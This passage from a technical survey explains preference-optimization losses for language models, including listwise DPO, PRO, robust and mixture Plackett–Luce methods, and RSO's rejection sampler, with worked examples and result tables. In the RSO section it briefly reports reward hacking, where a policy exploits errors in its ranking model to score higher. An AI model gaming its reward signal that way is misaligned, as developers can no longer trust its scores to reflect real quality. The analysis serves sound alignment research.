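RRHF and SLiC-HF break a ranked list into pairs and add up a loss for each pair. A loss can instead treat the whole ranking as a single observation and train the policy to make that ranking more probable. This requires a model of how people rank, and for this alignment researchers borrowed the Plackett–Luce model from statistics. According to *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025), Plackett and Luce introduced it independently. Luce started from an axiom about how people choose, and Plackett from an analysis of permutations.

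### Ranking as repeated choice

The model assumes that a person ranks K responses by choosing the best one, setting it aside, choosing the best of the rest, and so on. At each step, the chance of choosing a response is proportional to exp(r), where r is its reward. If y₁ is the best response and y_K the worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y_k)\big)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp\big(r(x,y_j)\big)}$$

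The last factor is always 1 because only one response remains. With two responses, the product equals its first factor, σ(r₁ − r₂), which is the Bradley–Terry probability.

Rafailov and colleagues use this formula to extend DPO to rankings. As in the pairwise derivation, they replace each reward with the implicit reward plus a term containing Z(x). In each fraction, that term multiplies the numerator and every part of the denominator by the same factor, so it cancels at every step. The negative logarithm of what remains is the listwise DPO loss:

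$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp(s_k)}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} \exp(s_j)}, \qquad s_k = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x)}$$

*C2-DPO* (2025) writes this loss as a series of K − 1 ordinary classification problems. In each, the correct class is the best remaining response, which is then removed from the list for the next problem. Rafailov and colleagues derived the loss in an appendix but, as Liu and colleagues point out in *LiPO*, reported no experiments with it.

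In the four-response example, the implicit rewards are 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 and −0.5, and the labels give the order A, B, C, D:

| Step | Choice | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A from A, B, C, D | 0.229 | 1.47 |
| 2 | B from B, C, D | 0.490 | 0.71 |
| 3 | C from C, D | 0.786 | 0.24 |

The probability of the whole ranking is 0.088, and the loss is 2.43. Before training, when all implicit rewards are zero, each of the 24 possible orders has a probability of 0.042. Training has therefore made the correct order about twice as likely, but the order B, C, A, D is still more likely, at 0.137.

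The first step contributes 61 percent of the loss because A should score above all three other responses and currently scores below two of them. This emphasis is partly built into the model. Even with equal scores, the three steps would contribute 1.39, 1.10 and 0.69, because the first choice is among four responses and the last is among two. Emphasizing the top of the list suits a policy that has to write one good answer, but it also makes labeling errors there more harmful.

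The gradient raises A and B, with weights of +0.77 and +0.13, and lowers C and D, with weights of −0.50 and −0.41. The sum of the DPO losses over all six pairs gave +1.47, +0.01, −0.81 and −0.67. Scaling the listwise weights so that A's is also +1.47 gives +1.47, +0.25, −0.95 and −0.78. The two losses push the policy in nearly the same direction, so it is not very surprising that Liu and colleagues later found listwise DPO no better than the pairwise version.

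### PRO

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, proposed the first alignment method built and tested around this kind of loss. They started from the pairwise loss for reward models, replaced the single rejected response with all the lower-ranked ones, and repeated this contrast for the second-best response, the third-best, and so on. They noticed the similarity to Plackett–Luce only afterwards.

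Preference ranking optimization (PRO) needs no reference model because it uses the length-normalized score p, as RRHF does. With r for the rewards from a separate reward model, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{\exp(p_k / T_k^k)}{\sum_{i=k}^{K} \exp(p_i / T_k^i)} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

$$T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i}\ \ (i > k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i$$

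L_SFT is the negative log-likelihood of the top response. Its weight γ is 0.05(K − 1)², which rises from 0.05 for a pair to 0.8 for five responses. SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, also scores responses by length-normalized likelihood without a reference model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives a Plackett–Luce version of SimPO.

Dividing a score by its temperature T is the same as multiplying it by the reward gap. This avoids penalizing a response that is almost as good as the one above it. In the second step of the example, with the labels as rewards, B leads C by only 0.05 and D by 0.50. Without temperatures, this step lowers C's score with a weight of 0.34 and D's with 0.25, so it lowers C's more strongly even though C is nearly tied with B. With temperatures, the weights are 0.02 for C and 0.12 for D. In an exact tie, the temperature would be infinite and the loss would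 not lower the score of the lower-ranked response.

The temperatures also make the loss raise the better response's score more than it lowers the others, because the better response uses the largest gap at that step. In the same step, B rises with a weight of 0.35, while C and D fall with a combined weight of 0.14. The plain Plackett–Luce loss does not change if every score falls by the same amount. With temperatures and at least three responses, such a fall increases the loss, so the temperatures serve part of the fine-tuning term's purpose.

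For the whole example, the ranking part of PRO's loss is 3.46. If the fine-tuning term averages over tokens, it adds 0.45 × 1.10, for a total of 3.95.

### PRO against RRHF and DPO

Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on about 161,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH data. They also extended each pair to a list of three by adding a response from Alpaca or ChatGPT, and used a reward model to rank the list. A different reward model scored the final responses, whereas RRHF used the same one for ranking and evaluation. The baselines included Chain of Hindsight, which trains a model on good and bad responses together, with prompts that label each as good or bad. The table gives the average reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

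| Method | Original pairs | With an Alpaca response | With a ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the best response | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 45.00 | 47.15 | 55.58 |
| RRHF | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| DPO | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| PRO | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

PRO beat RRHF by 3 to 5 points in each setting. The paper describes PRO as consistently ahead of all fine-tuned baselines, but DPO scored slightly higher on the lists that included an Alpaca response.

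PRO's lead on the original pairs can't come from learning a full ranking, because with two responses its ranking term is a pairwise logistic loss. The lead must come from other differences, such as the length-normalized score, the temperatures, the fine-tuning term or the tuning of the baselines. PRO's lead over DPO also didn't hold for every type of prompt. PRO scored 62.96 to DPO's 54.43 on harmlessness prompts, but 48.51 to DPO's 50.13 on the basic helpfulness prompts.

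Song and colleagues tested whether learning from the full order helps by keeping only the first step of the loss, which contrasts the best response with all the others. This lowered the reward by 0.6 points on the lists with an Alpaca response and by 0.2 points on those with a ChatGPT response. They conclude that the later steps help, but the effect is small compared with the gaps between methods. With three responses, the later steps only compare the second with the third, so longer lists could show a larger benefit. Some current methods omit these steps. *STAIF* (2026), for example, trains models to follow complex instructions by contrasting one good response with several bad ones, without ranking the bad ones.

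The fine-tuning term and the temperatures can partly substitute for each other. Removing only the fine-tuning term changed reward by at most about 2 points, but on the original pairs BLEU against the reference response fell from 21.5 to 9.9. Removing only the temperatures changed almost nothing. Removing both lowered rewards to 46.17, 32.33 and 43.16 in the three settings and BLEU to between 2 and 6. Song and colleagues explain that both components keep the model from penalizing decent responses too severely. Another likely cause is the loss of protection against falling likelihoods. The temperatures never gave pairs that protection, because both responses in a pair share one temperature. In runs without the fine-tuning term, removing the temperatures lowered reward by 7 points on pairs but by 25 to 27 points on lists of three.

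### Longer lists and stronger models

Song and colleagues extended the rankings to as many as five responses in four ways. They added three responses from Alpaca, three from ChatGPT, or one each from Curie (a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3), Alpaca and ChatGPT, with this mixed set added either in order of quality or in random order. Longer lists generally gave higher rewards. Extra Alpaca responses helped little after the first, while each ChatGPT response raised the reward further. Variety also helped, as adding one response from Curie and one from Alpaca worked better than adding two from Alpaca, even though Curie is the weaker model.

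These results do not isolate the effect of list length. An added ChatGPT response often becomes the top response, which the fine-tuning term trains the model to imitate, and that term's weight increases with list length. Imitation alone accounts for a large improvement, since adding one ChatGPT response raised the reward by 15.0 points for fine-tuning on the best response and by 12.6 for PRO. With lists of three, PRO came within 0.5 points of ChatGPT's reward of 68.48, but only after training on ChatGPT's responses.

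Adding a response from the policy itself was less useful. It lowered the reward from 55.35 to 54.20 on the original pairs and from 58.72 to 57.44 on the Alpaca lists, and raised it only slightly on the ChatGPT lists. In a simple version, the policy quickly overfit the training reward model, so Song and colleagues never ranked the new response first.

The human evaluation was small and compared PRO, trained on the original pairs, only with the preferred responses in the dataset. Annotators chose PRO in 22.5 percent of cases and the dataset response in 21.25 percent, and called the rest ties. GPT-4 favored PRO by 55.0 to 40.6 percent. The human result is a draw, though Song and colleagues present both results as support for PRO. Neither evaluation compared PRO with DPO or RRHF.

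Another argument for PRO is efficiency, since a list of K responses needs K − 1 contrasts instead of K(K − 1)/2 pairs. This makes little difference in practice, because most of the computation goes into the likelihoods of the K responses, which both approaches compute once per response, and comparing them takes almost no time.

Later papers often do not clearly distinguish PRO from listwise DPO. Liu and colleagues treat them as the same loss and compute both from implicit rewards, which leaves out PRO's own score, temperatures and fine-tuning term. Their results for "PRO" are therefore results for listwise DPO.

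### Near-duplicates, ties and errors at the top

Plackett–Luce assumes that the relative chance of choosing one response over another does not depend on what else is on the list. This assumption, called independence from irrelevant alternatives, fails when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose two different responses are equally good, so each has a one in two chance of being ranked first. With a near-copy of the second added, the model gives each of the three a one in three chance. A person who cares about content would still choose the first response about half the time.

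Near-duplicate responses are common in alignment data because several samples from the same model can differ by only a few words. Adding an exact copy of B to the four-response example, ranked directly below B, would lower the probability of choosing A first from 0.229 to 0.166 and raise the total loss from 2.43 to 3.86, although the copy adds no new information. Pairwise training doesn't avoid the problem, because a sum over all pairs also counts the copy as a separate response.

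Ties cause a different problem because the loss requires a strict order. B and C, with labels of 0.60 and 0.55, may well be equally good. If the developer doesn't want to choose between them, the correct probability is the sum over both orders, 0.088 for A, B, C, D and 0.075 for A, C, B, D, which gives a loss of 1.81. *Learning-to-Rank with Partitioned Preference* (2020) studies this case for ranking problems in general, with items divided into groups whose order is known but whose internal order is not. Summing over all consistent orders is infeasible for large groups, since 20 tied items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so the paper develops a faster way to estimate the model. In alignment, lists are usually short enough to compute the sum directly. Even eight tied responses have only 40,320 orders, all of which use the same eight scores. For pairs, *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization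 to Accommodate Ties* (2024) modifies DPO itself to allow ties.

Errors near the top of the ranking do the most damage. If the labels swap B and C, the weights on A and D stay almost the same, and only the two near-tied responses move in the wrong direction. In the correct ranking, all three steps push D down. If an error moves D from last place to first, the first step raises it with a weight of 0.92, and D then leaves the list, so no later step can push it down. The remaining steps also compare different sets of responses, and the downward weight on C more than doubles, from 0.50 to 1.10.

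### Allowing for a wrong ranking

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, changed the loss to allow for such errors. They suppose that the observed ranking may be wrong with a probability of up to ρ, and that an adversary chooses the replacement that hurts most:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\text{observed order}) + \rho \max_{\sigma} \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PL}}(\sigma)$$

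Wu and colleagues prove that the worst order sorts the current scores from lowest to highest, so finding the maximum doesn't require a search through all K! orders. In the four-response example, the worst order is D, A, C, B, with a loss of 4.66. With ρ = 0.05, the robust loss is 0.95 × 2.43 + 0.05 × 4.66 = 2.54. The added term pulls the highest score down and the lowest up, which keeps the policy from becoming too confident in any order. It does this for every list because the method cannot detect which rankings are wrong.

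For the offline test, they trained Qwen3 models on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses to each prompt, and corrupted some of the rankings. For near-tie noise, they swapped the two adjacent responses with the closest scores. For top-rank noise, they moved a lower response to first place. The table shows how well the 8-billion-parameter model ranked test responses, measured by Kendall's τ, a rank correlation.

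| Training rankings | Pairwise DPO | Listwise DPO | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% near-tie noise | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100% near-tie noise | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% top-rank noise | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100% top-rank noise | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

As expected, an error at the top of the ranking did far more harm than a swap between near-equal responses. The robust loss clearly helped only when every training ranking put the wrong response first, an extreme case in which all the methods did badly. Under the other kinds of noise, it beat listwise DPO by only 0.005 to 0.008, and the table has no error ranges. The robust loss was also sensitive to the choice of ρ, and with ρ = 0.10 it did worse than no correction in all five rows.

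Pairwise DPO ranked less accurately than listwise DPO at this size, but it learned only from chosen and rejected responses, not the full order. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model and clean labels, pairwise DPO was slightly better, at 0.298 to 0.288.

Wu and colleagues also ran an online test, in which the current policy wrote the candidates and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 compared the 8B model's answers with the preferred responses in the dataset. Without the correction, training on four candidates instead of two lowered the win rate from 25.0 to 23.8 percent, perhaps because the reward model has to make finer distinctions in a longer list. With the correction (ρ = 0.05), the win rates were 27.7 percent for two candidates and 28.9 percent for four, so most of the gain came from the correction.

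### Annotators who disagree

A ranking can also differ from another without either being wrong, because people want different things. A single Plackett–Luce model has only one score per response, so it averages conflicting groups together. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, fit a mixture instead, with a separate policy for each of k groups:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \sum_{c=1}^{k} \alpha_c\, P_c(\text{ranking})$$

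Here α_c is the share of rankings that come from group c, and P_c is the Plackett–Luce probability under that group's implicit rewards. Group membership is unknown, so the method alternates between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each group and retraining the groups' policies with those probabilities as weights.

Short rankings may not contain enough information to identify groups with different preferences. Li and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups, one ranking four responses A, B, C, D and the other B, A, D, C. Pairwise comparisons from both groups would show even splits between A and B and between C and D. They would not show that the people who prefer A also prefer C, so the groups could just as well have ranked the responses A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. Rankings of three leave the same ambiguity, and only a ranking of all four resolves it. More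 generally, a mixture of k groups has no unique solution when rankings contain 2k − 1 responses or fewer. Full rankings therefore have an advantage over pairs, which can't identify even two groups without further assumptions.

Most datasets have short rankings, so MoPLEx generates extra responses with the base model and places them, unordered, below the ranked ones. Li and colleagues prove that this can make the groups identifiable if there are at least k extra responses with distinct scores. The placement is an approximation. On UltraFeedback, trained ranking models scored 81 percent of the generated responses below the existing ones. To reduce the computation for long lists, the method computes exact scores for a few responses and estimates the others from gradients.

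Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on UltraFeedback rankings by four criteria (helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness), treating each criterion as a group and using only prompts for which the criteria gave different rankings. MoPLEx assigned 70.9 percent of rankings to the right group, while the best mixture of Bradley–Terry models assigned 27.2 percent correctly, close to chance. MoPLEx's policies also ordered 75.0 percent of response pairs correctly, compared with 58.2 percent for a single model trained with DPO and 63.3 percent for one trained with LiPO.

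Most of that second gain came from separating the groups. Accuracy fell to 65.5 percent with one Plackett–Luce model instead of a mixture, but only to 71.6 percent with a mixture trained on pairs from the same lists. Separation did not help on every criterion, since DPO and LiPO both ranked responses by truthfulness more accurately than MoPLEx did. These tests measure how well the policies rank existing responses, not how well they write. A developer who uses a mixture also has several policies and must decide which one should answer a given user.

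## Rejection sampling optimization (RSO), September 2023

In September 2023, Liu and colleagues at Google proposed rejection sampling optimization (RSO). Like SLiC-HF's sample-rank route, it trains on responses that the SFT model generates and a ranking model compares. They claimed that SLiC and DPO fit the same kind of classifier with different loss functions, and that the response pairs should come from the policy that training is meant to produce, rather than from the SFT model or the mixture of models behind a human-labeled dataset.

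### One classifier, three losses

DPO uses logistic regression to predict which of two responses people prefer, based on the difference between the responses' implicit rewards. A support vector machine (SVM) can make the same kind of prediction using a hinge loss. SLiC also uses a hinge loss but applies it to raw log-likelihoods, so Liu and colleagues call it "almost" an SVM and propose a version that measures likelihoods relative to the SFT model, as DPO does.

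Write Δ for the log-likelihood of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one under the policy, and Δ_ref for the same difference under the SFT model. The three losses are then

$$\text{raw hinge (SLiC): } \max(0,\; 1 - \gamma\Delta)$$

$$\text{normalized hinge: } \max\big(0,\; 1 - \gamma(\Delta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

$$\text{logistic (DPO): } \log\big(1 + e^{-\gamma(\Delta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})}\big)$$

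The constant γ plays the same role as β in the DPO loss. Liu and colleagues use a different letter because β has another role in their sampler. In the raw hinge, 1/γ corresponds to SLiC-HF's margin δ.

The table applies the losses to the four-response example, with γ = 0.1 for the two that use the reference model. The raw hinge has a margin of 1 in log-likelihood, as in SLiC-HF.

| Pair, better first | Lead in implicit reward | Logistic | Normalized hinge | Raw hinge |
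|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.5 | 0.97 | 1.5 | 36 |
| A over C | −0.3 | 0.85 | 1.3 | 26 |
| A over D | 1.0 | 0.31 | 0 | 41 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 | 6 |
| C over D | 1.3 | 0.24 | 0 | 16 |

Part of the difference in size comes from the scale. With γ = 0.1, the raw hinge would be 4.5 for A over B and 5.0 for A over D. But the order of the pairs also changes, because A over D has the largest raw hinge loss and no normalized loss. The SFT model already put the long response A 50 below the short response D in log-likelihood, and the normalized hinge reaches zero once the policy narrows that gap by 1/γ = 10, which is exactly how much it has narrowed. D is still far more probable than A, so the normalized loss removes most of the penalty for length by giving up SLiC's original goal of making better responses more likely in absolute terms.

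The normalized hinge's updates are also closer to DPO's than to SLiC's. It raises A and lowers C, each with a weight of 2, and does not update B or D. The logistic loss also raises A and lowers C, but it still lowers D.

Both normalized losses fit a classifier to the preferences, but only the logistic loss learns how strong each preference is. Suppose people prefer one response to another 70 percent of the time. The logistic loss, averaged over many such judgments, is lowest when the lead is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, which is the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model. If they prefer it 90 percent of the time, the best lead is 2.20. The hinge loss is lowest at a lead of 1 in both cases, so it learns only which response is better. Only the logistic loss can therefore recover the rewards, and with them the optimal policy, from Bradley–Terry preferences.

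The hinge loss has the advantage when the labels all favor the same response. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) notes that if a classifier can separate preferred from rejected responses perfectly, the logistic loss keeps rewarding a larger lead without limit, while the hinge loss stops doing so once the lead reaches its margin. The paper extends the shared view to a family of convex losses, including the squared loss (γ(Δ − Δ_ref) − 1)² of identity preference optimization (IPO), which penalizes a lead for being too large as well as too small. In its summarization experiments, the different losses performed similarly once each had a suitable β.

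### Does the source of the pairs matter?

Estimating the optimal policy by maximum likelihood doesn't require preference pairs sampled from that policy, though Liu and colleagues argue that it does, and Winata and colleagues repeat this as a theoretical requirement in their survey. Both losses fit a formula for the probability of a preference between two given responses, and, as Liu and colleagues point out, that formula doesn't depend on how the responses were obtained. With enough data and a policy flexible enough to express the true reward, pairs from any source that covers all the responses lead to the same answer. Any argument for better pairs therefore has to be based on what happens when these conditions fail.

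Real policies can't express every reward function. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO then finds the closest reward function the policy can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has a single parameter, which can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If nearly all the training pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO correctly raises the probability of the first but lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three. The average reward ends up below that of the untrained policy, even with unlimited, error-free data. With equal numbers of all three pairs, the same loss would favor the second response. Sampling pairs from near the optimal policy makes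 the fit most accurate for the responses that policy generates, which is a sensible aim but doesn't rule out such failures.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when users have different preferences, DPO's result also depends on the source of the pairs, even with full coverage and infinite data. In one of its examples, which has three responses, raising one response's share of the samples from 0.02 to 0.04 reverses how DPO ranks the other two.

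The strongest reason to care about where the pairs come from is that data is limited. If the SFT model writes a certain kind of good answer 1 percent of the time, only about 2 percent of its random pairs contain one. If the optimal policy writes it 30 percent of the time, 51 percent of that policy's pairs do, so labeling the same number of pairs provides much more information about it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun et al., 2026) quantifies this for a simplified model. With n pairs from a fixed source, the worst-case error of any method shrinks no faster than C/n, where C measures how poorly the source covers the optimal policy and equals 1 when the pairs come from the optimal policy itself.

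Even so, the optimal policy isn't necessarily the best source of pairs. If it gave nearly all its probability to one response, almost none of its pairs would be worth comparing. Kim and colleagues construct a sampler that chooses pairs for the information they provide, and prove that it needs only two rounds of training. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) finds, in a theoretical setting, that specially designed mixtures of samplers converge faster than uniform sampling. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem with a limited labeling budget.

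### The sampler

RSO cannot sample directly from the optimal policy before training, so it approximates this by sampling from the SFT model and keeping high-reward responses more often. This works because the optimal policy weights the SFT model's probability of each response by exp(reward/β). The procedure is rejection sampling in the statistical sense. Lambert notes that language-model developers borrowed the term for the simpler practice of keeping the responses that a reward model scores highest.

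RSO first needs a reward for each response, while its ranking model only compares two at a time. Liu and colleagues therefore compare every candidate with one randomly chosen SFT response, the baseline, whose reward they set to zero. The reward of a candidate that wins with probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so a win probability of 73 percent gives a reward of about 1. The sampler then works as follows:

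1. Draw 64 candidate responses to the prompt from the SFT model.
2. Find the highest reward r_max among the candidates that remain.
3. Accept each candidate with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), and remove accepted candidates from the list.
4. Recompute r_max and repeat until there are eight accepted responses.

The acceptance probability is the optimal policy's probability divided by the SFT model's, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. The normalizing constant Z(x) cancels, so the acceptance probability can be computed from the rewards alone. Every pass selects at least one response because the best remaining candidate always has an acceptance probability of 1. RSO then splits the eight responses into four pairs, and the ranking model labels the winner of each.

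If the four responses in the example are the candidates and their labels are the rewards, the acceptance probabilities in the first pass are:

| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 | nearly 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 |

As β approaches zero, the sampler accepts only the best remaining candidate in each pass. Keeping one response is then the same as best-of-n sampling, and keeping eight of 64 gives the top eight. With a very large β, the sampler accepts nearly every candidate, which amounts to ordinary sampling from the SFT model. Liu and colleagues tried β values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on Reddit TL;DR, and 0.5 gave the best result, as scored by the ranking model. A moderate β also limits the harm when the ranking model scores a response too high.

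The sample matches the optimal policy only approximately. Liu and colleagues prove that the match becomes exact as the number of candidates goes to infinity, but with 64 candidates the sampler can't supply a good response that the SFT model almost never writes. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) identifies such limited coverage as the main weakness of offline methods, and reports that a multi-step form of rejection sampling and an iterative version of DPO both beat RSO.

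The settings also depart from the statistical ideal used to justify RSO, which is to sample pairs from the policy being estimated. RSO's sampler uses β = 0.5, but its loss uses γ = 0.05. If the labels followed the Bradley–Terry model, a perfectly fitted logistic loss would lead to the optimal policy for β = 0.05. In the example, the sampler's target policy multiplies the SFT model's ratio of A's probability to D's by about five, while the loss's target multiplies it by about nine million. RSO thus draws its pairs from a policy somewhere between the SFT model and the loss's target, though this may still work well.

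### Nine combinations of loss and pairs

Liu and colleagues tested every combination of the three losses with three sources of pairs: the human-labeled dataset, eight samples from the SFT model, and eight samples chosen by rejection sampling. As in most of the SLiC-HF experiments, the policy had 770 million parameters and the ranking model had 11 billion. The tasks were Reddit TL;DR and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH data. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the policy's response to the reference.

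| Task | Loss | Human-labeled pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Raw hinge | 60.5% | 67.3% | 69.3% |
| | Normalized hinge | 66.6% | 68.5% | 70.8% |
| | Logistic | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| HH | Raw hinge | 15.7% | 30.7% | 32.6% |
| | Normalized hinge | 22.9% | 36.0% | 38.6% |
| | Logistic | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |

Normalizing the hinge helped in every comparison, by 1 to 6 points on TL;DR and 5 to 7 points on HH. The logistic loss beat the normalized hinge by another 0.6 to 3.6 points. That small lead may depend on tuning, since all three losses used γ = 0.05. It also reversed when Liu and colleagues tested the models trained for TL;DR on CNN/DailyMail news articles, where, with RSO samples, the normalized hinge had a win rate of 42.2 percent and the logistic loss 39.7 percent. Measuring likelihoods against the reference therefore matters more than the choice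 between hinge and logistic.

On HH, RSO improves on DPO by 17 points, from 24.0 to 41.0 percent. Using pairs of SFT samples accounts for 15.6 of those points, and rejection sampling adds the other 1.4. On TL;DR, the total gain is 4.1 points, of which rejection sampling contributes 2.8. Across both tasks and all three losses, rejection sampling adds a modest but consistent 1.4 to 2.8 points over SFT sampling.

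The larger step, from human-labeled pairs to SFT samples, changes the source of the responses, but it also replaces the human labelers with the ranking model and takes prompts from the fine-tuning set instead of the preference set. The experiment doesn't show how much each change contributes.

Liu and colleagues also tested RAFT and ReST (reinforced self-training), which fine-tunes on every candidate above a reward threshold. Both did much worse than RSO. RAFT scored 53.8 percent on TL;DR and 25.0 percent on HH. Its HH score was still slightly better than that of DPO trained on human-labeled pairs, which shows how poorly those pairs suited this policy.

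### Why not use all 64 samples?

In Liu and colleagues' test on TL;DR with the logistic loss, RSO's advantage over using eight SFT samples came more from selecting responses than from generating more of them. RSO generates 64 responses per prompt and keeps eight, which form four pairs. Pairing all 64 at random produced 32 pairs per prompt but a win rate of 68.8 percent, compared with 71.9 percent for RSO.

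The full tournament reached 71.1 percent, about three quarters of RSO's gain, without estimating the optimal policy. The remaining difference of 0.8 points is barely larger than the apparent measurement noise. Liu and colleagues report two PaLM 2-L win rates, 69.0 and 68.5 percent, for what seems to be the same model trained on eight SFT samples, with identical scores from the ranking model. Adding a tournament to RSO's eight samples did not improve its win rate. These results suggest that concentrating the pairs on good responses helps, but they don't show that the exact acceptance rule is important.

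### A larger policy and human raters

With an 11-billion-parameter policy and the logistic loss, the benefit of rejection sampling nearly disappeared on TL;DR but grew on HH. The TL;DR win rates were 85.0 percent for human-labeled pairs, 85.7 percent for SFT samples and 86.0 percent for RSO. On HH they were 52.8, 66.8 and 70.3 percent, a gain of 3.5 points for RSO over SFT samples. One possible reason for the small gain on TL;DR is that the larger model's summaries were already so good that better pairs could improve them only slightly.

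Human raters saw a larger difference. They compared responses from three policies, one for each source of pairs. Three raters judged each comparison, and a majority vote decided the result. The table shows the share of comparisons each policy won; in the rest, raters had no clear favorite.

| Task | Loss | Human-labeled pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Logistic | 21% | 10% | 48% |
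| | Normalized hinge | 21% | 11% | 46% |
| HH | Logistic | 15% | 22% | 31% |
| | Normalized hinge | 13% | 22% | 33% |

RSO won most often in all four tests. Its average quality ratings were also higher, but sometimes only slightly. With the normalized hinge on HH, raters gave RSO 3.60 out of 5 and SFT samples 3.56. The human evaluation is the best evidence that rejection sampling improves on SFT sampling, because the raters did not use the ranking model.

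### Reliance on the ranking model

RSO uses the ranking model to score the candidates, label the pairs, select the checkpoint and provide one of the evaluation metrics. The model agreed with the human preference in only 70 percent of held-out comparisons from HH, slightly less than on TL;DR. A response it overrates is more likely to be accepted by the sampler and then more likely to be labeled the better one in its pair, so the same error can affect training twice. If the model gave D in the example a reward of 0.9 instead of 0.1, D's acceptance probability would rise from 0.20 to 1, and the policy might learn to prefer D to B or C.

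The ranking model's scores can differ widely from those of other judges. On HH, the logistic RSO policy beat the reference in 86.9 percent of comparisons under the ranking model, but in only 41.0 percent under PaLM 2-L. Its win rate was 59.2 percent under a separate "gold" reward model that Liu and colleagues trained on PaLM 2-S. The gold model learned from the same human comparisons as the ranking model, so it may share some of its errors. On TL;DR, the ranking and gold models both gave their highest scores to the raw hinge loss with RSO samples, while PaLM 2-L ranked it below both normalized losses with the same samples. Liu and colleagues attribute the raw hinge's high ranking-model scores to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in the reward model.

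RSO also requires more computation before training than SLiC-HF. Each prompt needs 64 generated responses and 67 comparisons (63 to score the candidates and four to label the pairs), compared with eight and seven for SLiC-HF's sample-rank. Liu and colleagues report that sampling and ranking still took less than 10 percent of total training time. As in SLiC-HF, this work runs in parallel, and each comparison requires just one output token. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) makes a similar compromise, generating one batch of responses from the model before DPO training to avoid consulting a judge throughout. Later methods instead train on fresh samples from the current policy.

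## Noise-contrastive losses with explicit rewards: InfoNCA and NCA, from 2024

RSO computes a reward for every response but trains on pairs, so the policy learns which response is better but not by how much. Developers often discard even more information. The team behind Zephyr, a public chat model from 2023, had four scored responses per prompt but trained with DPO on only the best one and a random other. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, proposed two losses, InfoNCA and NCA, that use all K responses to a prompt and their numerical rewards. Both turn alignment into a classification problem, an idea from noise-contrastive estimation.

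### Noise-contrastive estimation and InfoNCE

An energy-based model gives every item x a score f(x) and a probability exp(f(x))/Z, where the normalizer Z is the sum of exp(f) over all possible items. Like the Z(x) in the RLHF optimum, this sum usually has far too many terms to compute, which rules out ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE), which Gutmann and Hyvärinen set out in a 2012 paper, avoids the sum. It mixes real items with an equal number of samples from a known noise distribution p_n and trains a classifier to tell them apart. For a real distribution p, the best possible classifier outputs

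$$P(\text{real} \mid x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + p_n(x)} = \sigma\big(\log p(x) - \log p_n(x)\big)$$

Suppose the noise distribution gives a sentence a probability of 0.01, and 80 percent of the copies of that sentence in the mixture are real. The sentence's probability in the real data must then be 0.04, four times as high. A good classifier can therefore be used to recover the real distribution. NCE builds the classifier from the model itself, with f(x) − log Z in place of log p(x). *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling* (2026) explains that NCE treats Z as an extra parameter to learn. If the learned Z is too small, the model overestimates every probability and classifies too much noise as real, so training raises Z.

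InfoNCE, a variant from 2018, uses groups of K items, of which one is real and the others are noise. The classifier has to pick out the real one:

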